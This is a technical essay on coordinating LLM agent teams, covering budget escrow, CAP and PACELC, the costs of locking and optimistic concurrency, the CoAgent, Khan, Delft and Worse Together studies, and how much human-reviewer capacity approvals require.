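When a budget is divided among agents in advance, an agent may have to refuse a purchase the team can afford. For example, agent 1 can't buy a 30-dollar licence if it has only 10 dollars, even though the team has 40. In Ju's terms, dividing a resource in advance can turn a task that needs coordination into one that doesn't, but the new task is slightly different, because the agents guarantee that they won't exceed the limit but no longer guarantee that they can use all the money.

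Agents can also transfer shares. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, present a replicated counter that does this on top of an eventually consistent database. In terms of the budget, agent *i* may spend

available*ᵢ* = initial share*ᵢ* + received*ᵢ* − given*ᵢ* − spent*ᵢ*.

If agents 2 and 3 each give their 10 dollars to agent 1, it can spend 10 + 20 − 0 − 0 = 30 dollars and buy the licence. This purchase needs coordination because agent 1 has to wait for both transfers, but smaller purchases still don't. If agent 1 can reach only one other agent, it has at most 20 dollars and can't buy the licence.

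Under this scheme, an outdated view can cause an unnecessary refusal but not an overspend. Each agent's own record shows everything it has spent and given away, because nobody else can do either on its behalf. The record may be missing only money that other agents have sent, so the agent's estimate of what it may spend can be too low but never too high. With an ordinary shared total, delay makes the remaining budget look larger than it is.

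Splitting the whole budget equally among the agents is seldom best. The overseer could instead give each agent 3 dollars and keep 28 in reserve. Agents could then buy pens without asking, and any one of them could buy the 30-dollar licence by requesting the reserve and adding it to its own share. The overseer would therefore also see the larger purchases. The best sizes for the shares and the reserve depend on what the agents are likely to buy, and a poor forecast leads to more requests but not to overspending.

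Zhu and Wang adapt escrow to agents that delegate work. An agent that starts a helper must give it part of its own share of the budget, and the system deducts that amount before the helper can spend it. The system must also avoid counting a share twice. If two helpers report to the same agent and both refer to the same 10 dollars, that agent has 10 dollars, not 20. Zhu and Wang prove that total spending stays within the budget if several assumptions hold, including that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the maximum charge. An agent with its own credit card could spend more than its share. Zhu and Wang tested the system with crashes, repeated messages and broken connections, but only in small simulations without language models.

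Escrow works for amounts that can be divided among agents. A rule that only one agent at a time may edit the production settings has a limit of one, which can't be divided. One agent has to hold the whole share while the others wait for it to pass the share on, so escrow here is the same as a lock.

Reducing a limit is harder than setting it. Suppose the overseer wants to cut the team's budget from 100 to 80 dollars while the four agents still hold 10 dollars each. The overseer has to get 20 dollars back from agents that may be spending the money at that moment, and can't count any share as returned until the agent holding it confirms the return. A disconnected agent can keep spending its share, so the overseer has to treat that money as spent.

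## What stronger guarantees cost

Coordination takes time, and how much depends on what agents are waiting for. Database researchers have mostly studied network delays, which last milliseconds. An agent may wait minutes for another agent's model to finish reasoning, and a person who must approve every action can hold up a whole team.

### The CAP theorem and PACELC

Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002 that no replicated store can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once (the CAP theorem). Consistency here means linearizability. Availability means that every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets an answer. Partition tolerance means that the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

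The proof is short when applied to the ledger. Suppose the connection between replicas A and B breaks while both show 60 dollars spent, and agent 1 then records its 30-dollar licence at A. Availability requires A to confirm the purchase without hearing from B. When the overseer later reads the total at B, availability requires B to answer too. B has received nothing since the break, so it returns 60, but linearizability requires 90.

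Under CAP, designers must choose between consistency and availability only while the network is partitioned, so the theorem gives no reason to accept stale reads at other times. The common summary, "pick two of three", is misleading because designers can't choose a network that never fails. CAP also defines availability so strictly that a store counts as unavailable if it refuses requests on the smaller side of a partition, even if it serves everyone else and most users notice nothing. The theorem doesn't rule out weaker consistency models, since replicas can provide causal consistency throughout a partition if each user stays with one replica.

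Kleppmann (2015) adds that the CAP theorem doesn't cover response times, which often matter more than network faults. An answer that takes an hour still meets the theorem's definition of availability.

Daniel Abadi's PACELC, published in 2012, covers response time as well as availability. If there is a partition (P), a replicated system must trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it must trade latency (L) against consistency (C). The second trade-off exists because a replica must either wait for other replicas or risk giving an old answer. A system can make the two choices separately. Abadi classed Cassandra's default settings as giving up consistency in both cases, and the database VoltDB as keeping it in both.

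PACELC is a way to classify designs, not a theorem, and it doesn't specify how much latency a given level of consistency adds. Like CAP, it doesn't cover the gap between reading state and acting on it.

### The least delay that linearizability requires

Attiya and Welch's *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* calculates a minimum latency for linearizability, which depends on how much the network's delay varies. In Kleppmann's summary, if the slowest message takes *u* longer than the fastest, no algorithm can provide linearizability with reads faster than *u*/4 and writes faster than *u*/2. These limits apply to the slowest operations, so some reads and writes may be quicker.

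The variation in message delay matters because machines without perfectly synchronised clocks can't determine exactly when a message was sent. Every machine can therefore receive the same information in two runs even if one machine's operations took place earlier in the second, since different message delays hide the shift. A machine that responds too quickly gives the same answer in both runs, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

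Suppose messages between two data centres take between 40 and 120 milliseconds, so *u* is 80 milliseconds. The slowest linearizable reads then take at least 20 milliseconds and the slowest writes at least 40. According to *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency (Extended Version)* (2016), sequential consistency requires waiting in only reads or only writes, while linearizability requires it in both. An earlier bound still applies: a read and a write together take at least as long as a message. Designers could therefore make every dashboard read instant by making every purchase wait, but under sequential consistency the dashboard could still show an old total.

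For most agents, these delays are small. Forty milliseconds is less than 1 percent of the 5.4 seconds an agent's step took in the *S-Bus* experiments. Latency alone is seldom a good reason to give an overseer, or an agent about to spend money, an eventually consistent view. Better reasons are the price of strong reads and the need to keep working when the network fails.

### What an overseer gives up during a network fault

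When a fault cuts agents off from their overseer, the system can either block actions that need approval or let them proceed unchecked. Blocking stops safe work along with harmful work, because nobody can tell them apart without the information the fault has cut off.

Suppose 200 agents each take six actions an hour that need approval, and the overseer would refuse one in 50. A ten-minute fault affects about 200 actions. Blocking them all prevents the four that the overseer would have refused, but delays the 196 that it would have approved. If each delay costs 1 dollar and each harmful action 20 dollars, blocking costs 196 dollars and prevents 80 dollars of damage. If each harmful action costs 10,000 dollars, blocking prevents 40,000 dollars of damage and is worth it.

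Designers have to choose the rule agents will follow during a connection fault before it happens, because agents can't consult the overseer during it. They also need to set a time limit, because a broken connection and a slow one look the same at first. A short limit often causes the system to treat ordinary delays as faults, but a longer one makes agents wait longer before the rule takes effect.

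The choice can differ by action. A system can block payments but let agents keep editing drafts, which someone can correct later. If each agent holds a share of the budget in escrow, agents can still make small purchases without exceeding the joint limit.

### Two-phase locking and optimistic concurrency control

Two-phase locking is one of two standard ways databases make concurrent tasks serializable. A task takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Several tasks can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents other tasks from holding any lock on it. A task collects locks in the first phase and releases them in the second, when it can take no new ones. In the usual version, it keeps all its locks until it commits. The outcome is the same as if the tasks had run one at a time, in the order they obtained their last locks.

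For example, agents 1 and 3 both take a shared lock on the ledger and read 60 dollars. Each then needs an exclusive lock to record a 30-dollar purchase, but can't get it while the other holds a shared lock. This is a deadlock, so the database aborts one of the tasks, in this case agent 3's. Agent 1 records its purchase, and agent 3 starts again, reads 90 dollars and finds that it can't afford the desk.

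Optimistic concurrency control uses no locks while a task runs. The database keeps a list of what the task has read and holds its writes in a private buffer. When the task is ready to commit, the database checks whether any item on the list has changed since the task read it. If not, it installs the writes. Otherwise it discards them and the task starts again.

Both methods are designed for short tasks. A database transaction may hold a lock for milliseconds, but an agent holds one while its model generates text. If four agents each take an exclusive lock on the ledger, reason for 81 seconds and then record a purchase, they need 324 seconds in total, although they could have done the same reasoning in parallel in 81.

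The overhead of optimistic control grows even faster with task length. If others change the relevant data at an average rate λ, a task of length *T* finishes undisturbed with probability exp(−λ*T*), so it needs exp(λ*T*) attempts on average. The table assumes one relevant change every ten minutes and a complete restart after each failed check.

| Length of the task | Average number of attempts | Average total time |
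|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1.00 | 10 milliseconds |
| 3 minutes | 1.35 | 4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 7.4 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 403 | 17 days |

Restarting the task as soon as a conflict occurs would cut the average time to finish a 20-minute task to about 64 minutes, which is still more than three times the length of the task.

Lyu and colleagues point out that agents' broad searches add to the problem, because they mean more items to lock and more changes that can trigger a restart. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that query databases choose each statement after reasoning about earlier results. A database therefore can't plan its locks in advance, as it could if it knew all the statements from the start.

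Some agent actions also fit neither optimistic control nor locking. Optimistic control holds back writes until the final check, but an agent repairing a live cluster has to make a change and see its effect before it can choose the next step. With locking, the system ends a deadlock by aborting a task and undoing its writes, which may not be possible on the cluster.

### Keeping unfinished work instead of undoing it

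A system can avoid repeating an agent's reasoning by never rolling back. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes a product from the database company Chroma in which many agents maintain a wiki. Each agent receives a batch of material, searches for relevant pages and updates them. A batch can take several minutes, and if it restarts, the agent has to search and reason again.

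In Chroma's scheme, an agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when it first reads it. An older batch that needs the page takes the lock from a younger one, which prevents deadlocks. The younger batch must restart, but its earlier edits stay in the wiki. In one case, the model found on its second attempt that it had already added the material and had the sources to prove it.

This works because a half-updated wiki is still useful. The same scheme would be dangerous for a transfer between budgets. If an agent withdrew 40 dollars from the software pot and lost its lock before adding the money to the equipment pot, the ledger would show a total of 60 dollars when the team actually has 100. Escriva gives no figures for speed or cost, so the account shows that the scheme can work but not how much it saves.

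An earlier version of the product used Git to merge separate edits to files. Some agents gave up when they met conflicts, which an overseer could easily miss. In three of eight such cases, the agent stopped after repeated conflicts, and in four it stopped because someone had changed the page since the agent read it. Only the eighth agent correctly concluded that its edit was unnecessary. Repeated refusals can therefore lead to missing work as well as delay, so an overseer should count both abandoned and completed updates.

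### CoAgent's notices and repairs

Lyu and colleagues' system, *CoAgent*, lets agents continue after a conflict and repair only the affected work. This is possible because a language model, unlike an ordinary transaction, can often determine whether a change matters to its plan.

1. **Order.** Before the agents start, the system gives each a rank. The final result should match a run in which they worked one at a time in that order.
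2. **Reads.** An agent sees the writes of agents with lower ranks, but not those of agents with higher ranks, even if they have already happened.
3. **Writes.** A write takes effect at once. If a lower-ranked agent writes after a higher-ranked one, the system undoes the later-ranked writes where necessary and puts them back in order. It can do this because each tool must prepare a reverse action before it changes anything.
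4. **Notices.** If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked one has already read, the system adds a notice with the new value to the second agent's context. That agent decides whether its plan still holds and repairs the steps that depended on the old value.
5. **Irreversible actions.** An agent can't send an email or make a payment until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

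Without the ranks, notices could go back and forth forever. Suppose the software and equipment budgets both start at 80 dollars. Agent 1 must set the software budget to half the equipment budget, and agent 2 must set the equipment budget to half the software budget. If each agent responds to the other's changes, they take turns setting their budgets to 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on. With ranks, agent 1 sets software to 40 and never has to respond to agent 2. Agent 2 sets equipment to 20, or corrects it to 20 after a notice, and both agents are finished.

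Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result is serializable if every tool declares what it reads and writes and every agent responds correctly to notices. This guarantee applies only once all agents have finished and no notices are pending. Until then, the system may undo a write that an overseer has already seen. An overseer asked to approve a payment halfway through would therefore need to wait for the lower-ranked agents too.

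Four methods were tested on the conflict in which one agent copied a faulty image while another was repairing it. Running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds.

| Method | Time | Was the copy correct? | Effect on the copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | None |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Yes | Waited about 21 seconds and redid its work |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds | Yes | Discarded about 32 seconds of work |
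| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes | Changed one setting |

Under locking, both agents first read large parts of the cluster and then blocked each other's writes. With CoAgent, the copying agent got a notice 15.7 seconds into the run. It reread the image, saw that only that setting was wrong, and replaced it. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the change that prompted it.

### How the methods compared over 100 trials

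The full test used ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials of each pair under each method. The agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

| Method | Speed, compared with one agent at a time | Tokens, compared with one agent at a time | Failures and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | 87% of trials failed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
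| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | 5% of trials failed after a misjudged notice |

Locking removed nearly all the benefit of running agents in parallel, and optimistic control was slower than running them one at a time. CoAgent kept most of the speed, but its correctness depended on the model. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice it received mattered. The error rate per notice could be different.

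A five percent error rate may be acceptable for drafts, but it is high for payments or permissions. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors. Some caution is reasonable, because the notices that Liu, Fang and Qian tested still left many answers wrong. Those notices reported only that a file had changed, while CoAgent's include the new value, which probably explains much of the difference. An overseer's commit guard can still check the final action where a mistake would be serious.

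The tools also need preparation. CoAgent can't let agents run arbitrary commands, because it can't determine what a command reads or how to reverse it, so a second agent writes suitable tools on request. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, including 12 that change the cluster, and found a reverse action for all 12. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, against 45 for agents with an ordinary command line, and took 20 percent less time. The gain came mainly from having a useful list of tools rather than from better handling of conflicts, but it suggests that the preparation can be worth the effort when a team does many similar tasks.

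### Khan's cost measurements

Khan found much lower overhead for some of the same methods. In a paired comparison on the planner-and-executor workload, an optimistic form of snapshot isolation used about 8 percent more tokens than no protection. In the original 900 sessions, the two were too close to tell apart.

Locking also cost little on two workloads, but not on the ticket workload with three agents. In that workload, the price of a session rose from about 0.32 to 0.52 US cents with GPT-4o, a factor of 1.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from about 1.24 to 2.77 cents, a factor of roughly 2.2, and the median session time rose from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. Khan concludes that protection doesn't have to bring the tenfold cost increase that people often assume.

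The conclusion is right for these sessions, but some of them were cheap because the system dropped work instead of repeating it. In the workload with an editor and a reviewer, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every session. The model had already generated the review, so the session cost about as much as before, but the review never reached the shared document. An overseer who compares only the bills could miss this loss and conclude that the protection was inexpensive.

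A separate experiment measured what happens when agents do repeat their work. Khan varied the number of agents and the number of items they competed for, over 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini. The extra tokens rose in a straight line with the abort rate:

extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × abort rate.

The measured increase was about 10 percent at an abort rate of 0.09, and the formula gives about 100 percent at a rate of 0.93. Each abort required roughly one more generation, regardless of how the experiment caused the conflict.

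### A repaired plan in the Delft study

Mraz and colleagues measured the cost of planning around conflicts. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 four programming tasks and averaged the results over five runs. One task was to remove an outdated argument from Django, a web framework. One agent changed the central definition, three others updated the code that used it, and a final step combined their work.

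Running the steps one at a time produced no errors. Running the three updates in parallel after the central change took about 40 percent less time, but the combined program failed. Two agents had written to the same test file, and one relied on a value that the central change had deleted. The researchers gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missed dependencies. Its new plan succeeded with both models, ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one and used a similar number of tokens.

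The repair lost about half the time saved, since running 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. The comparison seems to leave out the failed run. If that run took 60 percent of the sequential time and the repaired one took 81 percent, the two together took 1.41 times as long as one sequential run. Learning dependencies from failed runs therefore saves time mainly on tasks that a team repeats.

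Coordination didn't always help in this study. In the easiest task, the instructions already described the important dependencies, and agents without coordination repaired earlier faults themselves and finished up to 2.4 times as fast as coordinated agents. In two harder tasks, the planners misunderstood the problem, so their plans failed regardless of step order.

### Why the figures differ

The three studies measured different things, so their figures can all be correct.

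| Study | Length of the work | How often agents conflicted | What the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | About 50 seconds for the pair timed in detail | In every pair, by design | Preparing the tools |
| Khan | Mostly under half a minute per session | From almost never to always | Writes that the system dropped |
| Mraz and colleagues | One programming task with several steps | At two points in the plan | Apparently, the failed first run |

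How often agents conflict probably explains most of the gap between 8 percent more tokens and 83 percent more. The 8 percent comes from a workload in which a planner and an executor took turns, so they had little chance to conflict. The 83 percent comes from tasks in which agents conflicted in nearly every trial. Khan's experiment with different abort rates covers both ends of this range.

Job length also matters, and none of these tests resembles a job that runs for hours. A restart that loses 30 seconds of work in a test could lose an afternoon's work in such a job, and a longer job also has more time to run into a conflict. To predict how much work their own team would lose, designers need its abort rate and the average amount of work each abort discards, both of which they can record while the system runs.

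### Reading messages before placing an order

A team can also adopt a much smaller measure than full serializability. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of 4, 8 or 16 users whose personal assistants filled a shared food order or arranged a booking. In each case, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the group succeeded if the final order respected it.

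The assistants got the request to the inbox of the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent. When the agent had not read the request, it acted on an old view even though the newer information had already arrived, and the final order respected the request far less often.

The researchers then added a check to the ordering tool that blocked each order until the agent had read all its messages. They reran group orders that had failed without the check.

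| Change before the rerun | Success with Claude Opus 5 | Success with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must first read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Reading check, notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A plain rerun often succeeded by chance, so the benefit of the reading check is its gain over the first row, 28 and 32 percentage points. Giving one agent sole control of the order barely helped, presumably because that agent could still order before reading. Written rules against ordering early helped, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent that served all the users.

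The check adds little delay because an agent waits only to read messages that have already arrived, not for other agents to finish or reply. For the same reason, it can't catch a request sent one second after the order, and two agents that have read all their messages can still overspend a budget if neither has announced its purchase. An overseer could use the same check on approvals by disabling the "approve" button until the reviewer has opened every new message about the action.

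Agents that communicate more sometimes do worse. In another of the study's settings, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases when they could send messages and in 81.0 percent when they shared only the calendar and patient notes.

### Human reviewers as the coordination point

A person is usually the most expensive participant to wait for. Take again the 200 agents that each make six guarded actions an hour, and suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per action. The team produces 200 × 6 = 1,200 requests an hour, which need 2,400 minutes of review, or 40 people reviewing at once. Covering all 168 hours of a week would take 168 employees who each work 40 hours.

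Even this is too few, because reviewers who are busy every minute cannot catch up after a burst of requests. Keeping them busy only 80 percent of the time would take 50 people on duty. Each agent also spends 12 minutes of every hour waiting for its six two-minute reviews, even if a reviewer is always free.

Fewer reviewers are needed if only irreversible actions wait. If these make up a fraction *p* of all guarded actions, the reviewers have 40*p* hours of work in each hour.

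| Share of actions that wait | Reviewers, if always busy | Reviewers, if busy at most 80% of the time | Waiting time per agent per hour, without queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 50 | 12 minutes |
| 25% | 10 | 13 | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 1.2 minutes |
| 1% | 1, busy 40% of the time | 1 | 7 seconds |

Small groups of reviewers handle bursts less well than large ones. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, a request waits about one second for a free reviewer when there are 50, but about a minute when there are five who are equally busy. A team of 50 that cuts its reviews to a tenth may therefore want six or seven reviewers rather than five.

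The shares in the table are assumptions, since none of the studies above measured how many of an agent's actions are irreversible. The share surely varies with the work. Mraz and colleagues note that programmers can usually hold back or reverse changes, whereas effects in supply chains and incident response are often visible immediately and hard to undo. CoAgent's 12 reversible cluster tools are encouraging for computer operations, but an agent might use one irreversible tool more often than the other 12 together.

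Reducing reviewers' work this way also depends on correctly sorting actions into reversible and irreversible, so it would be safer to treat a new tool's actions as irreversible until someone has tested undoing them.

Hiring more reviewers won't speed up approvals if every action needs the same lock. If an agent locks the shared budget while a reviewer spends two minutes on its purchase, the team can complete at most 30 purchases an hour, whether it has one reviewer or 40. Reserving only the purchase amount avoids this bottleneck.
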